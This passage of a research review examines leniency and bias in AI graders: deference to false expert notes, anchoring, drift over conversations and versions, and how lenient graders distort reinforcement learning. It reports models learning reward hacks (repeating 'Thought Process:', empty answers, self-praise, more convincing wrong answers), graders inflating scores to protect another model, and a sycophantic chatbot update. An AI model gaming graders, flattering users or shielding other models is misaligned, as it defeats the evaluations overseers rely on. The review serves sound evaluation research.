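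Some of the reversals would have happened without a note. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same pairs of answers with identical instructions, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Brown and colleagues also tried a weaker note, in which somebody admits to having only skimmed the work. That note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's. Noise could explain a fair part of the 11%, but not why the expert's note overturned almost three times as many.

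When the graders reversed a verdict, they had usually reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records. The grader confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, then failed the agent, writing that it would "defer to the expert's judgment". A panel of three models, one of them Opus itself, classified 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's this way. The two open-weight graders more often cut their checks short or invented a reason to agree. By contrast, in much of the default leniency in grading agents, the grader seems not to notice the fault at all.

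How much a note changed Sonnet's marking depended heavily on what the note claimed, how confidently it did so, and who it came from. Brown and colleagues showed Sonnet failed attempts and a list of possible faults, then measured what share of the faults it had left unmarked it would add after reading a note. Sonnet added about half to two-thirds of them when the note said the faults were present, but less than a quarter when the note only suggested checking for them. The same claim had about twice as much effect coming from a human expert as from another language model (80% and 38%).

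A grader that is unsure should give some weight to an expert's opinion, just as a reviewer can use an author's record to help estimate the quality of a paper. But these notes always contradicted the grader's own verdict, so the "expert" was right only when the grader had been wrong, which was about a quarter of the time for Opus and Sonnet. Over all of Sonnet's verdicts, the notes corrected 81 mistakes and caused 78, leaving its accuracy almost unchanged, while Opus's fell by 14 points. With a real expert, who would be right far more often, the same deference might improve a grader's accuracy. It is worrying, though, that the graders kept deferring after they had checked the facts.

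### Easier to condemn than to excuse

The notes could favor either a pass or a fail, so Brown and colleagues could compare the two errors directly. The table shows how often a false note made the graders fail good work they had passed, and how often it made them pass bad work they had failed.

| Tasks | Good work condemned | Bad work excused |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
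| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Programming (SWE-bench) | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five collections, all but programming, the graders were easier to make too harsh than too lenient. Brown and colleagues suspect that programming differed because the agents' passing tests made good programs harder to reject, or because the graders had seen this widely used collection in training.

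A grader's default leniency might explain part of the asymmetry. A lenient grader usually rejects work only for an obvious fault, so its correct rejections should be hard to overturn, while its correct passes include many that it was less confident about. A single fault is also enough to fail a task, and a grader that looks hard for one can usually find it. After reading a false note, one grader marked down an agent because two of its three text-editing macros weren't "meaningful", although the task didn't require them to be.

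Low scores from an earlier reviewer also make graders harsher. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. Some prompts said the text was a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark. With these prompts, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

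Psychologists call it anchoring when an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. But in closer tests of two models, the exact previous score made little difference, and most of the effect came from adding the note about an earlier attempt. The graders may have marked the text down because they were told it had already failed. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed them a high previous score, so we don't know whether one would raise grades as much as a low score lowered them. Grades fell by only 0.05 points for code review, compared with about 0.3 for the other tasks. This fits the idea that graders are harder to sway when standards are firmer, although creative writing was no more affected than factual questions.

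### When the grader sees what others answered

Sometimes the grader sees other people's answers to the question but no opinions about the work it is grading. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, a model answered a factual question, read the views of six named people and answered again. The six people were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Six graders then scored the model's second answer twice, once with the people's views in the prompt and once without.

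The researchers estimated how much seeing the six people's views changed each grader's scores. A positive number means the grader scored the same answer higher when those people were right and lower when they were wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, the effect was +0.64 in log-odds for Mistral 7B. It was negative for Gemma 2 9B (−0.33), Llama 3.1 8B (−0.24), GPT-5.4-mini (−0.17) and GPT-4o (−0.10), and close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

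A negative number could have two causes. The grader may have deferred to the group, finding an answer that copied its mistake more convincing because six people agreed with it. Or an answer that resisted the mistake may have looked better beside six wrong ones. The analysis doesn't separate answers that agreed with the group from those that didn't, so we can't tell which happened. It does show that removing the other answers from the prompt could raise one grader's scores and lower another's.

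### Leniency, deference or both?

The evidence for deference is much stronger. Stakes made three graders somewhat more lenient, mainly towards borderline answers, and hardship stories made almost no difference when the rules were clear. An expert's opinion overturned verdicts in both directions, and did so more easily when it was harsher than the grader's verdict. If the graders' main bias were towards kindness, they should instead have accepted excuses for bad work and resisted unfair criticism of good work.

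Graders might be more lenient when the stakes are high because they defer to what the company seems to want. A company that announces a release to millions of users presumably hopes for high scores, and a grader could infer this without caring what happens to the model. Deference would explain why the promise of release and the threat of retraining both led to milder verdicts. It doesn't easily explain why some graders inflated scores to protect another model, since nobody had asked them to and their past cooperation with that model made a difference.

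An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the consequence the same and changing what the company seems to want. In both versions, the grader would be told that low scores lead to retraining. It would also be told that the company hopes to avoid retraining in the first version, and that the company is worried about missing unsafe answers in the second. A lenient grader should become milder in both versions, while a deferential one should become milder in the first and stricter in the second.

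## Do graders become more lenient as time passes?

Examiners often become stricter or more lenient while marking an exam, but they don't tend to shift in the same direction. The pattern is much the same when one version of a model grader replaces another, although one 2026 experiment found that model graders became more lenient as a conversation went on.

### Examiners over days and years

Meadows and Billington, in a review of research on exam marking, describe a 2000 study in which Congdon and McQueen followed 16 examiners of children's writing for seven days. Two trained examiners marked each piece of work, and scripts from the first day were marked again at the end. Ten of the 16 examiners differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last.

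It is unclear whether experience prevents this. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) found that individual markers of an English essay varied significantly in accuracy over time, and that novices, experienced markers and team leaders changed in similar ways. But in a 1991 study of people judging school drama, novices' severity changed almost four times as much over a month as experts'.

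Examiners can also change how they mark without their average mark changing. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students can take for college credit. Some examiners' accuracy changed significantly as the marking went on, and others changed how they used particular scores. For example, an examiner who stops giving both the highest and the lowest marks may have the same average as before.

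Studies that report which way graders drift disagree. In a 1968 study, examiners marked history papers more severely on the second day than on the first. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) followed examiners through five periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* compares successive rounds of a large American test. Mathematics marking was stable, marking of short English answers became slightly more severe, and essay marking became more lenient on some traits and more severe on others. The combined effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

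Markers of England's 2008 national English tests for 14-year-olds became more lenient over time. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a University of Bristol report, compares their scores with those of an expert panel on the same scripts. On the shorter of two writing tasks, experienced markers started out 0.4 marks too severe and new markers 0.9. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become more lenient by about a quarter of a mark and new markers by about half a mark, which made their marking more accurate. These markers knew they were being checked and could lose their jobs, which may have made them unusually careful.

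Many studies of drift would miss a change shared by all examiners. The Rasch model compares examiners with each other, so if they all become half a mark more lenient, their relative severity stays the same. To detect a shared change, researchers need scripts whose correct marks they already know. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) uses 644,670 scores that 1,329 markers gave to short English answers. Experts had already scored these answers, and the scoring system mixed them in with ordinary work. Individual markers' accuracy varied from day to day, but the group's accuracy didn't change over time. The study measured the size of errors, not their direction, but a large shared shift towards leniency would normally have made the errors bigger.

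Grade inflation is a shared change of this kind. A Harvard teacher who became more lenient over the past 20 years did so along with other teachers. Examiners work from a marking scheme and specimen scripts that stay the same, so one who drifts doesn't change the standard for the others. Random drifts also largely cancel out when averaged. If 16 examiners each shift independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, the standard deviation of their average shift is only 0.1.

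### What has to change before a model can drift

A model's score for a piece of work comes from a probability distribution:

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{work},\ \text{context},\ \text{weights})$$

The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and the context is everything in the prompt except the essay. If a developer sends each essay in a new conversation with the same instructions, the weights and context are the same for the thousandth essay as for the first. Neither fatigue nor the previous 999 essays can affect the model's scores. The scores may vary at random, but the average score the model would give a particular essay can't rise during the day.

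A model's standard can drift only if its context or weights change. The context changes if earlier essays and scores stay in the conversation, or if a memory system stores notes and adds them to later prompts. The weights change when a company replaces the model, and changes to the software that runs it can also affect scores. Average scores can also rise without drift, for example if students learn that long introductions earn higher marks. The grader is then too generous to their work, even though it would still give last year's essays the same marks.

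### Earlier items in the same conversation

Developers often put many items in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how this affects verdicts on tasks that included spotting harmful comments and grading short answers. They put the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. On those two tasks, changing the batches altered 11% to 22% of the decisions of five small open models and 6% to 15% of those of four larger models. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions had much less effect.

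The models remained about as good at separating the two kinds of item as when they graded one item at a time, with AUROC changing by between −0.033 and +0.010. Xie and Alanwar explain how small changes in a model's underlying scores can alter so many decisions. If a grader accepts everything above a threshold, the share of decisions that change grows with the square root of the variance due to context. For example, if the underlying scores follow a bell curve, half the items pass, and a share $v$ of the variance comes from the batch, then

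$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1-v)$$

If the batch accounts for only 1% of the variance, 4.5% of the decisions change. At 4% of the variance, 9% do.

Xie and Alanwar edited a grader's output and found that both its earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts affected its later verdicts. Neighbouring work affects human markers too. Meadows and Billington describe a 1975 experiment in which student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Later researchers warned markers about this effect or gave them model essays, but neither measure removed it.

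These effects depend on what comes before an item, so they don't by themselves make a grader more lenient as a session goes on. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) tested graders on work from advanced software engineering courses and found that scores differed significantly between independent grading and grading in one continuous chat. That difference doesn't necessarily mean the graders became more lenient over time.

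*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) provides more direct evidence of leniency. It describes exams in which a student chats with one model while a second, GPT-5.2, updates its assessment after every turn. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 grade the finished transcripts of 41 attempts using the same rules, and the comparison suggested that GPT-5.2 had given the top grade too easily. Either the change of model or reading each transcript all at once could explain the difference, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 grade the whole transcripts too. They found that the difference came from the turn-by-turn method, not the model.

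The turn-by-turn grader seems to have given students too much credit for points they made only after detailed follow-up questions. A human examiner could make the same mistake by giving a hint and later forgetting to allow for it. This leniency builds up during an exam, but the evidence comes from one deployment, and the researchers regraded only ten transcripts themselves.

Stored scores can affect grading in later conversations. Kapetanovic and colleagues designed their experiment with low previous scores to imitate a system that keeps old scores through several rounds of revision. The exact old score mattered little in that experiment, so a low score shouldn't lead to lower and lower scores in later rounds.

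### Repeated suggestions

A grader that discusses a mark with the author of the work may hear several arguments for raising it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. Seventeen models first chose between two answers. In each later turn, the researchers suggested another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch.

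On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the models' average accuracy was 16.4 percentage points lower than when they saw all the options at once. When the correct response was "none of the above", it was 32.4 points lower. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 2.3 points when it had to defend a correct answer and by 29.5 points when it had to reject a series of wrong ones. A grader that has rightly refused to give credit is in a position more like that of a model rejecting wrong answers. These models weren't grading, though, so the figures don't show how often a student could persuade a grader to raise a mark.

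The more wrong suggestions a model receives, the more likely it is to accept at least one, even if it doesn't become more compliant as the conversation goes on. If it has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, it has a 34% chance of accepting at least one of four.

Other evidence suggests that drift in long conversations can level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, gave three open models tasks such as playing a customer with a particular goal. At each turn, they measured the divergence $D_t$ between the model's word predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They then fitted

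$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

If $b$ is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and the divergence settles at $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, that level was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal lowered it to 17.6. Random measurement error alone can make $b$ negative, so a negative $b$ is weak evidence that something counteracts the divergence. But the divergence also stayed within a fairly narrow range in the customer conversations, which is better evidence that it didn't keep growing.

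Dongre and colleagues used a different kind of measure from Guo and colleagues, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Guo and colleagues counted a question as permanently lost once the model switched to a wrong answer, so their success rate could only fall, while Dongre and colleagues' measure could recover. Dongre and colleagues' measure also didn't track leniency, and a grader could settle at a standard that is stable but too generous.

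### New versions

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested a common assumption that newer graders are harsher. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals, along with anchor items for comparing the versions. Each version's weights stayed fixed.

| Version change | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient on both the anchors and the proposals |
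| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on the anchors, less clearly so on the proposals |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Higher average, but 93% of the proposals' scores were identical |

In Mistral's case, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were also replaced. With so many identical scores, choosing the top 30% mostly means choosing among ties. A random choice would replace 70% of the selection on average, so most of the change may be arbitrary.

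Zhang and Yang also gave both versions the same basic facts about each proposal, or the same statements of its defects, but this didn't close the remaining gap between the versions. The versions therefore seem to have differed partly in how heavily they penalised defects, not only in whether they noticed them.

The Brazilian essay scores didn't all move in the same direction either. Sunkavalli found shifts of 133, 125, 71, 45 and 19 points on the 1,000-point scale, three in one direction and two in the other. The shifts averaged 79 points in size, but only 11 once opposite directions cancel out. All five came from one hosting platform, where the software around the model may have changed along with the weights.

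This resembles the unpredictable drift of individual examiners, but it can affect more students. Most students are unaffected when one of 1,329 human markers becomes more lenient, but if a school system uses one model for every essay and the host replaces it, everyone's marks can move at once, as they do in grade inflation.

### Testing with anchor items

Exam boards look for drift by mixing work of known quality into ordinary marking. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) describes how a panel of experienced examiners chose benchmark essays for the Advanced Placement exam and agreed on their scores. Other examiners then received copies during live marking.

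The method suits model graders even better, because a model can grade an essay in a new conversation without remembering it from last time. A developer would choose work from across the scale, have people agree on its scores, and keep the prompt, rubric and settings fixed. The grader would mark these anchors several times at the start, to show how much its scores vary by chance, and again at regular intervals and after every version change. With $n$ anchors, the drift by time $t$ is

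$$D_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{i,t}-s_{i,0}\right)$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the score of anchor $i$ at time $t$. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and a test usually has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift 2.8 times that size. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points on a 1,000-point scale, 20 essays are enough to detect a shift of about 31 points, but a shift of 19 points takes about 55 essays. In practice, Sunkavalli's set of 20 anchor essays caught four of the five version shifts.

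The developer should also check the spread of the anchors' scores and how many good and bad anchors pass, because Mistral's average alone would not have shown the bunching. Some anchors should be ordinary submissions, since Gemma's shift was clearer on specially constructed anchors than on the proposals. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 gradings are enough to show how a new version's grading has changed.

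Anchors also help separate changes in the grader from changes in the work. If students' average score rises by 0.5 points and the anchors' average rises by 0.3, better work accounts for about 0.2, provided the grader's standard shifted equally for both. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for deciding whether the grader or the system it grades has changed. It tests the method on a switch to a smaller grading model and on a stricter prompt, which tells the grader to choose the lower score when unsure between two.

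The method is designed to be "anytime-valid", meaning that its false-alarm rate stays below a set limit however often a developer checks the results. Ordinary tests lack this protection. A developer who ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

To test for drift within a conversation, a developer could place the same anchor first, tenth and twenty-fifth in a batch, with the other items in random order, and compare its scores with the score it gets when graded alone. If the anchor's score rises steadily with its position over many such batches, the grader is becoming more lenient as the conversation continues.

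## How do leniency and training feed each other?

Training could make a model lenient, because people tend to reward answers they like. A lenient grader could also spoil the training of other models, because they learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The evidence for this second effect is much stronger.

### Training on approval

Developers train language models to give answers that people prefer. In a common method, a person picks one of two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. This puts the model in a similar position to a teacher whose career depends on student evaluations. If people choose praise for their poems slightly more often than criticism, the model learns to praise poems.

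The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

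Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response. This test had the same weakness as the training, since asking users whether they approve of a model can't show that it is sycophantic. The episode doesn't prove that the thumbs-up reward caused the problem, though. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

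Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how strongly people favor agreeable answers in three collections of human preferences. From the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, they subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For users' claims about their own actions or work, the category closest to grading, the differences were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points when the claims were valid, and 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5 when nobody could verify them.

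People's choices therefore sometimes reward undeserved agreement, but they don't show a general preference for flattery. A model could learn to agree too much even if most of the agreement in its training data is deserved.

AI graders can teach agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to reward flattery. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI grader that applied either one of these rubrics or a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, copies trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had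 been 0.3 points after 10 steps. With 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

None of this evidence concerns marks. Comparing a model's grading before and after this kind of training can't isolate any leniency the training causes, because the training also teaches the model to grade. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that models with 8 and 12 billion parameters couldn't apply a rubric at all beforehand, and one of them gave only 0s and 10s.

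A better test would start with a model that can already grade. One copy would receive further training that rewards agreement, another would receive training that rewards correction, and both would mark the same essays. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' pairs of models come close to this design, but models this small are likely to be poor graders. Until somebody runs such a test, approval training is only a plausible cause of leniency in some situations, such as when the user wrote the work being graded. It doesn't seem to make models lenient in general, because most of them mark school essays more harshly than people do.

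### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning with a model grader, a model writes several answers to the same question and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives answer $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

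Here $r_i$ is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are for all the scores in its group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If only the correct answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets $0.75/0.43$, or +1.73. The table shows the results for other graders.

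| Grading | Correct answers (2) | Wrong answers (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answers pass | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| The same, plus an equal bonus for all eight | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Two wrong answers also pass | +1 each | +1 for two, −1 for four |
| Everything passes | 0 | 0 |
| Only one correct answer passes | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |

Giving every answer the same bonus changes nothing because the mean rises by the same amount. When two wrong answers also pass, they get half the encouragement. When every answer passes or every answer fails, the model learns nothing from the question. The severe grader in the last row discourages a correct answer but doesn't encourage any wrong ones.

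Some of the leniency in earlier experiments would therefore do little harm in training. An author's name or a warning about consequences is normally the same for all eight answers, so if it raises every score by the same amount, the bonus cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if it pushes some answers over a pass mark, or if the best answers reach the maximum score before receiving the full bonus. The more serious problem is a bonus that only some of the eight answers receive, such as one for a confident tone or for falsely claiming to have finished the task.

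Let $a$ and $b$ again be the shares of good and bad work that a grader accepts, and $p$ its overall pass rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

If half the answers are good, this gap is 2 for a perfect grader. It is 0.6 for a grader that accepts 96% of good work and 75% of bad work, which are roughly the rates of the lenient graders of programming feedback. The theory predicts that a model will still learn if $a$ is larger than $b$, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. If they are equal, it will learn nothing, and if $b$ is larger, it will come to give mostly bad answers. Rad and colleagues confirmed this pattern by adding random errors to the grading of Python programs.

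False passes seem to do slightly more damage than false fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports the final scores from Rad and colleagues' experiment when $a-b$ was 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 under accurate grading.

### When training tolerates false passes

Random grading errors sometimes do little harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B to write short programs and reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of its groups of answers. With accurate grading, the final score was 0.890 out of 1. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 0.02, although the margins of error allow larger drops. Reversing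 the results of 10% of individual programs lowered it more, by about 0.04.

Tolerance for grading errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of mathematics training in which Qwen2.5 7B improved from 5% to 72% even when the grading results were reversed on 40% of the questions. With accurate grading, it reached 76%. Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

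Real graders repeat some of their errors. A weak set of tests accepts the same faulty program every time, so a model trained on those tests could learn to write it. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using a collection of programming tasks with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of a small model with those tests and another with a stricter set of about 105 tests per task, then scored both copies on new tasks with the stricter kind of tests.

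The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 percentage points, but the copy trained on them finished only 0.2 points behind the other copy. Zhang had registered the analysis in advance, and the data make a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. About half of the 2,821 false passes were for programs that really were wrong, and the rest came from flaws in the tests.

The false passes didn't become more common during training, and the model had already made the same mistakes before training began. The wrong programs also differed from one another, so there was no single trick for the model to learn. This is good evidence that training can work despite some false passes, but it covers only 400 training steps and models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The graders were sets of tests, which don't respond to persuasive writing.

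### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

False passes are much more dangerous when they reward something that a model can easily repeat. Random false passes fall on different wrong answers each time, so their effects largely cancel out. But if a grader always accepts answers with a particular feature, each of those answers trains the model to produce that feature more often.

In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader passed any arithmetic answer that contained the word "python". The model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under accurate grading. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it.

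Models also learn these tricks when no experimenter has planted them. In another study in the review, the grader gave higher scores to openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In a third, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers, which the grader accepted. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) warns that a model can also learn to raise its score by praising its own output.

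In ordinary training, the exploitation is usually subtler. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. Either a weaker grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had newly begun to mark as met, and counted how many of these new credits a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

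| Training grader | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

Before training, only 10.3% of GPT-4o mini's judgments on medical answers were false passes, so a developer who checked the grader only then would have badly underestimated the problem. As training went on, the grader made more of the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

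Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split with another model, Qwen3 8B. GPT-4o mini's scores for Qwen's medical answers rose to 72% during training. Scores from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either grader can't explain why one grader's scores rose while the other's fell, because it would shift that grader's whole curve up or down. Claude's standards could have suited the later answers less well, but those answers had also become more uniform and template-like, which is further evidence that they got worse.

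Plesner and colleagues could compare the grader's scores with real test results. When a small model, Qwen3 4B, graded programs by predicting whether they would pass their tests, the scores it gave kept rising while the trained model's true performance peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. Performance peaked at 0.871 with a larger grader and at 0.900 with accurate grading. Training with the small grader still helped, since the model had scored 0.487 before training. The researchers ran the experiment only once with each grader.

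Developers have a financial reason to use graders that are easy to exploit. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini. Sun and colleagues consider the most reliable graders of computer-use agents far too expensive for training, which needs millions of judgments.

A stronger grader doesn't help when the rubric is flawed. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, leading models judging without a rubric preferred the answers the trained model gave before training to those it gave afterward, even when the strong grader did the training. The later answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric mainly rewarded completeness. The grader applied the rubric correctly, so this isn't leniency in the sense used here.

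### Models that grade themselves

If a model grades its own answers, the misunderstandings that caused its errors may also affect its training reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 4B answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without an answer key. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Over two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the acceptance rate did not inflate.

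This could have happened because the model became a more lenient grader or because its wrong answers became more convincing. To find out, Zhou had the original model grade the new wrong answers. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers had become more convincing. Gemma 3 12B, a model from a different company, also accepted more of the wrong answers (76% before training, 92% after), so self-preference can't explain the result either.

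The signal for training is the gap between the grader's acceptance rates for good and bad answers, $a-b$. When the model in training graded itself on the full set of problems, training reduced this gap from 0.31 to 0.06.

Selection alone can have a similar effect. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 tasks and pick the one it judged best. The model's acceptance rate for a single program exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. For the programs it picked, the gap was 59 points, although they were hardly any better (29% passed their tests, compared with 27%).

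The mathematics result is an extreme case because Zhou told the model to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. When the model could show its reasoning, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 points. On a set of factual questions, scores did not inflate. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is nearly always right has little room to inflate its scores. The result also depends partly on chance, since when Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs but not in the other two.

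Other methods have trained models on AI judgments without this problem. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a small model improved about as much on medical and science questions when it judged itself as it did with much larger graders. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the grader gave a probability that each answer was right, and over 25,600 answers its average score never exceeded the true accuracy. But short experiments may miss later failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Within about 260 steps, the reward's accuracy fell from 80% to 48% while the reward kept rising.

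Almost all the evidence comes from small models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used one from the Qwen family. It is also unclear whether the two effects form a loop. A model trained on a lenient grader's scores might grade its successor leniently, but Zhou's results show only that its answers become harder to grade.

### Do inflated grades harm models as they harm students?

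Students can respond to inflated grades by studying less, but a model trained with GRPO can't, because GRPO compares each answer only with others from the same group, much as a teacher does when marking on a curve.

The comparison with grade inflation works better for the loss of information. If every graduate has straight A's, transcripts don't help an employer choose between them. Similarly, a training algorithm learns nothing from a question if every answer to it passes. The employer can still interview candidates or ask for references, but a training algorithm usually has only the scores.

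Students also learn what a particular teacher overrates, but most get only a few dozen marks a year, and they can still tell when a mark is undeserved. A training run can include tens of thousands of scores, and each one directly changes how the model behaves. The closest human parallel may be drilling for an exam, which can raise students' results in the current course without helping them in the next one.

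A lower pass mark kept some struggling students from repeating a year, and it might sometimes help a model in training too. If all eight of its answers to a hard question fail, the model learns nothing, but passing the best two would give it examples to learn from. This would work only if the grader could identify which wrong answers were closest to being right.

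## Which remedies for lenient grading work?

Grades fall at colleges that limit top grades, and AI graders become fairer when developers remove irrelevant information from the prompt. But lowering a grader's average marks doesn't help it detect faults, and many remedies that make a grader stricter also make it reject more good work.

### Limits on top grades

The share of A grades at Princeton rose from 30% in 1974 to 48% in 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. In April 2004 the faculty set targets for every department. A's, including A-minuses, were to make up less than 35% of grades in courses and less than 55% in independent work, measured over three years. Princeton University reported that the share was 40.9% in the policy's first year.

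The policy may not have caused all of the fall in grades. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) describes a committee review, which found that grades had started to fall a year before the policy began, as teachers became more aware of the problem. The committee found no sign that the policy had hurt graduates' chances of jobs or further study, as critics had feared, but it still recommended dropping the targets, mainly because they caused stress. Its chair, Clarence Rowley, said some students deliberately avoided helping each other for fear of losing an A, according to WHYY's *Princeton nixes suggested limit on 'A' grades*.

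Princeton's departments have set their own grading standards since 2014, and two-thirds of the university's grades are now in the A range. In *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026), Rowley says the committee may have been "overly optimistic" about leaving the standards to departments.

Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, provides better evidence because its limit affected only some departments. From autumn 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, a B-plus. Economics and most sciences already met this limit. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used those departments as a comparison group:

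$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{capped}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{uncapped}}$$

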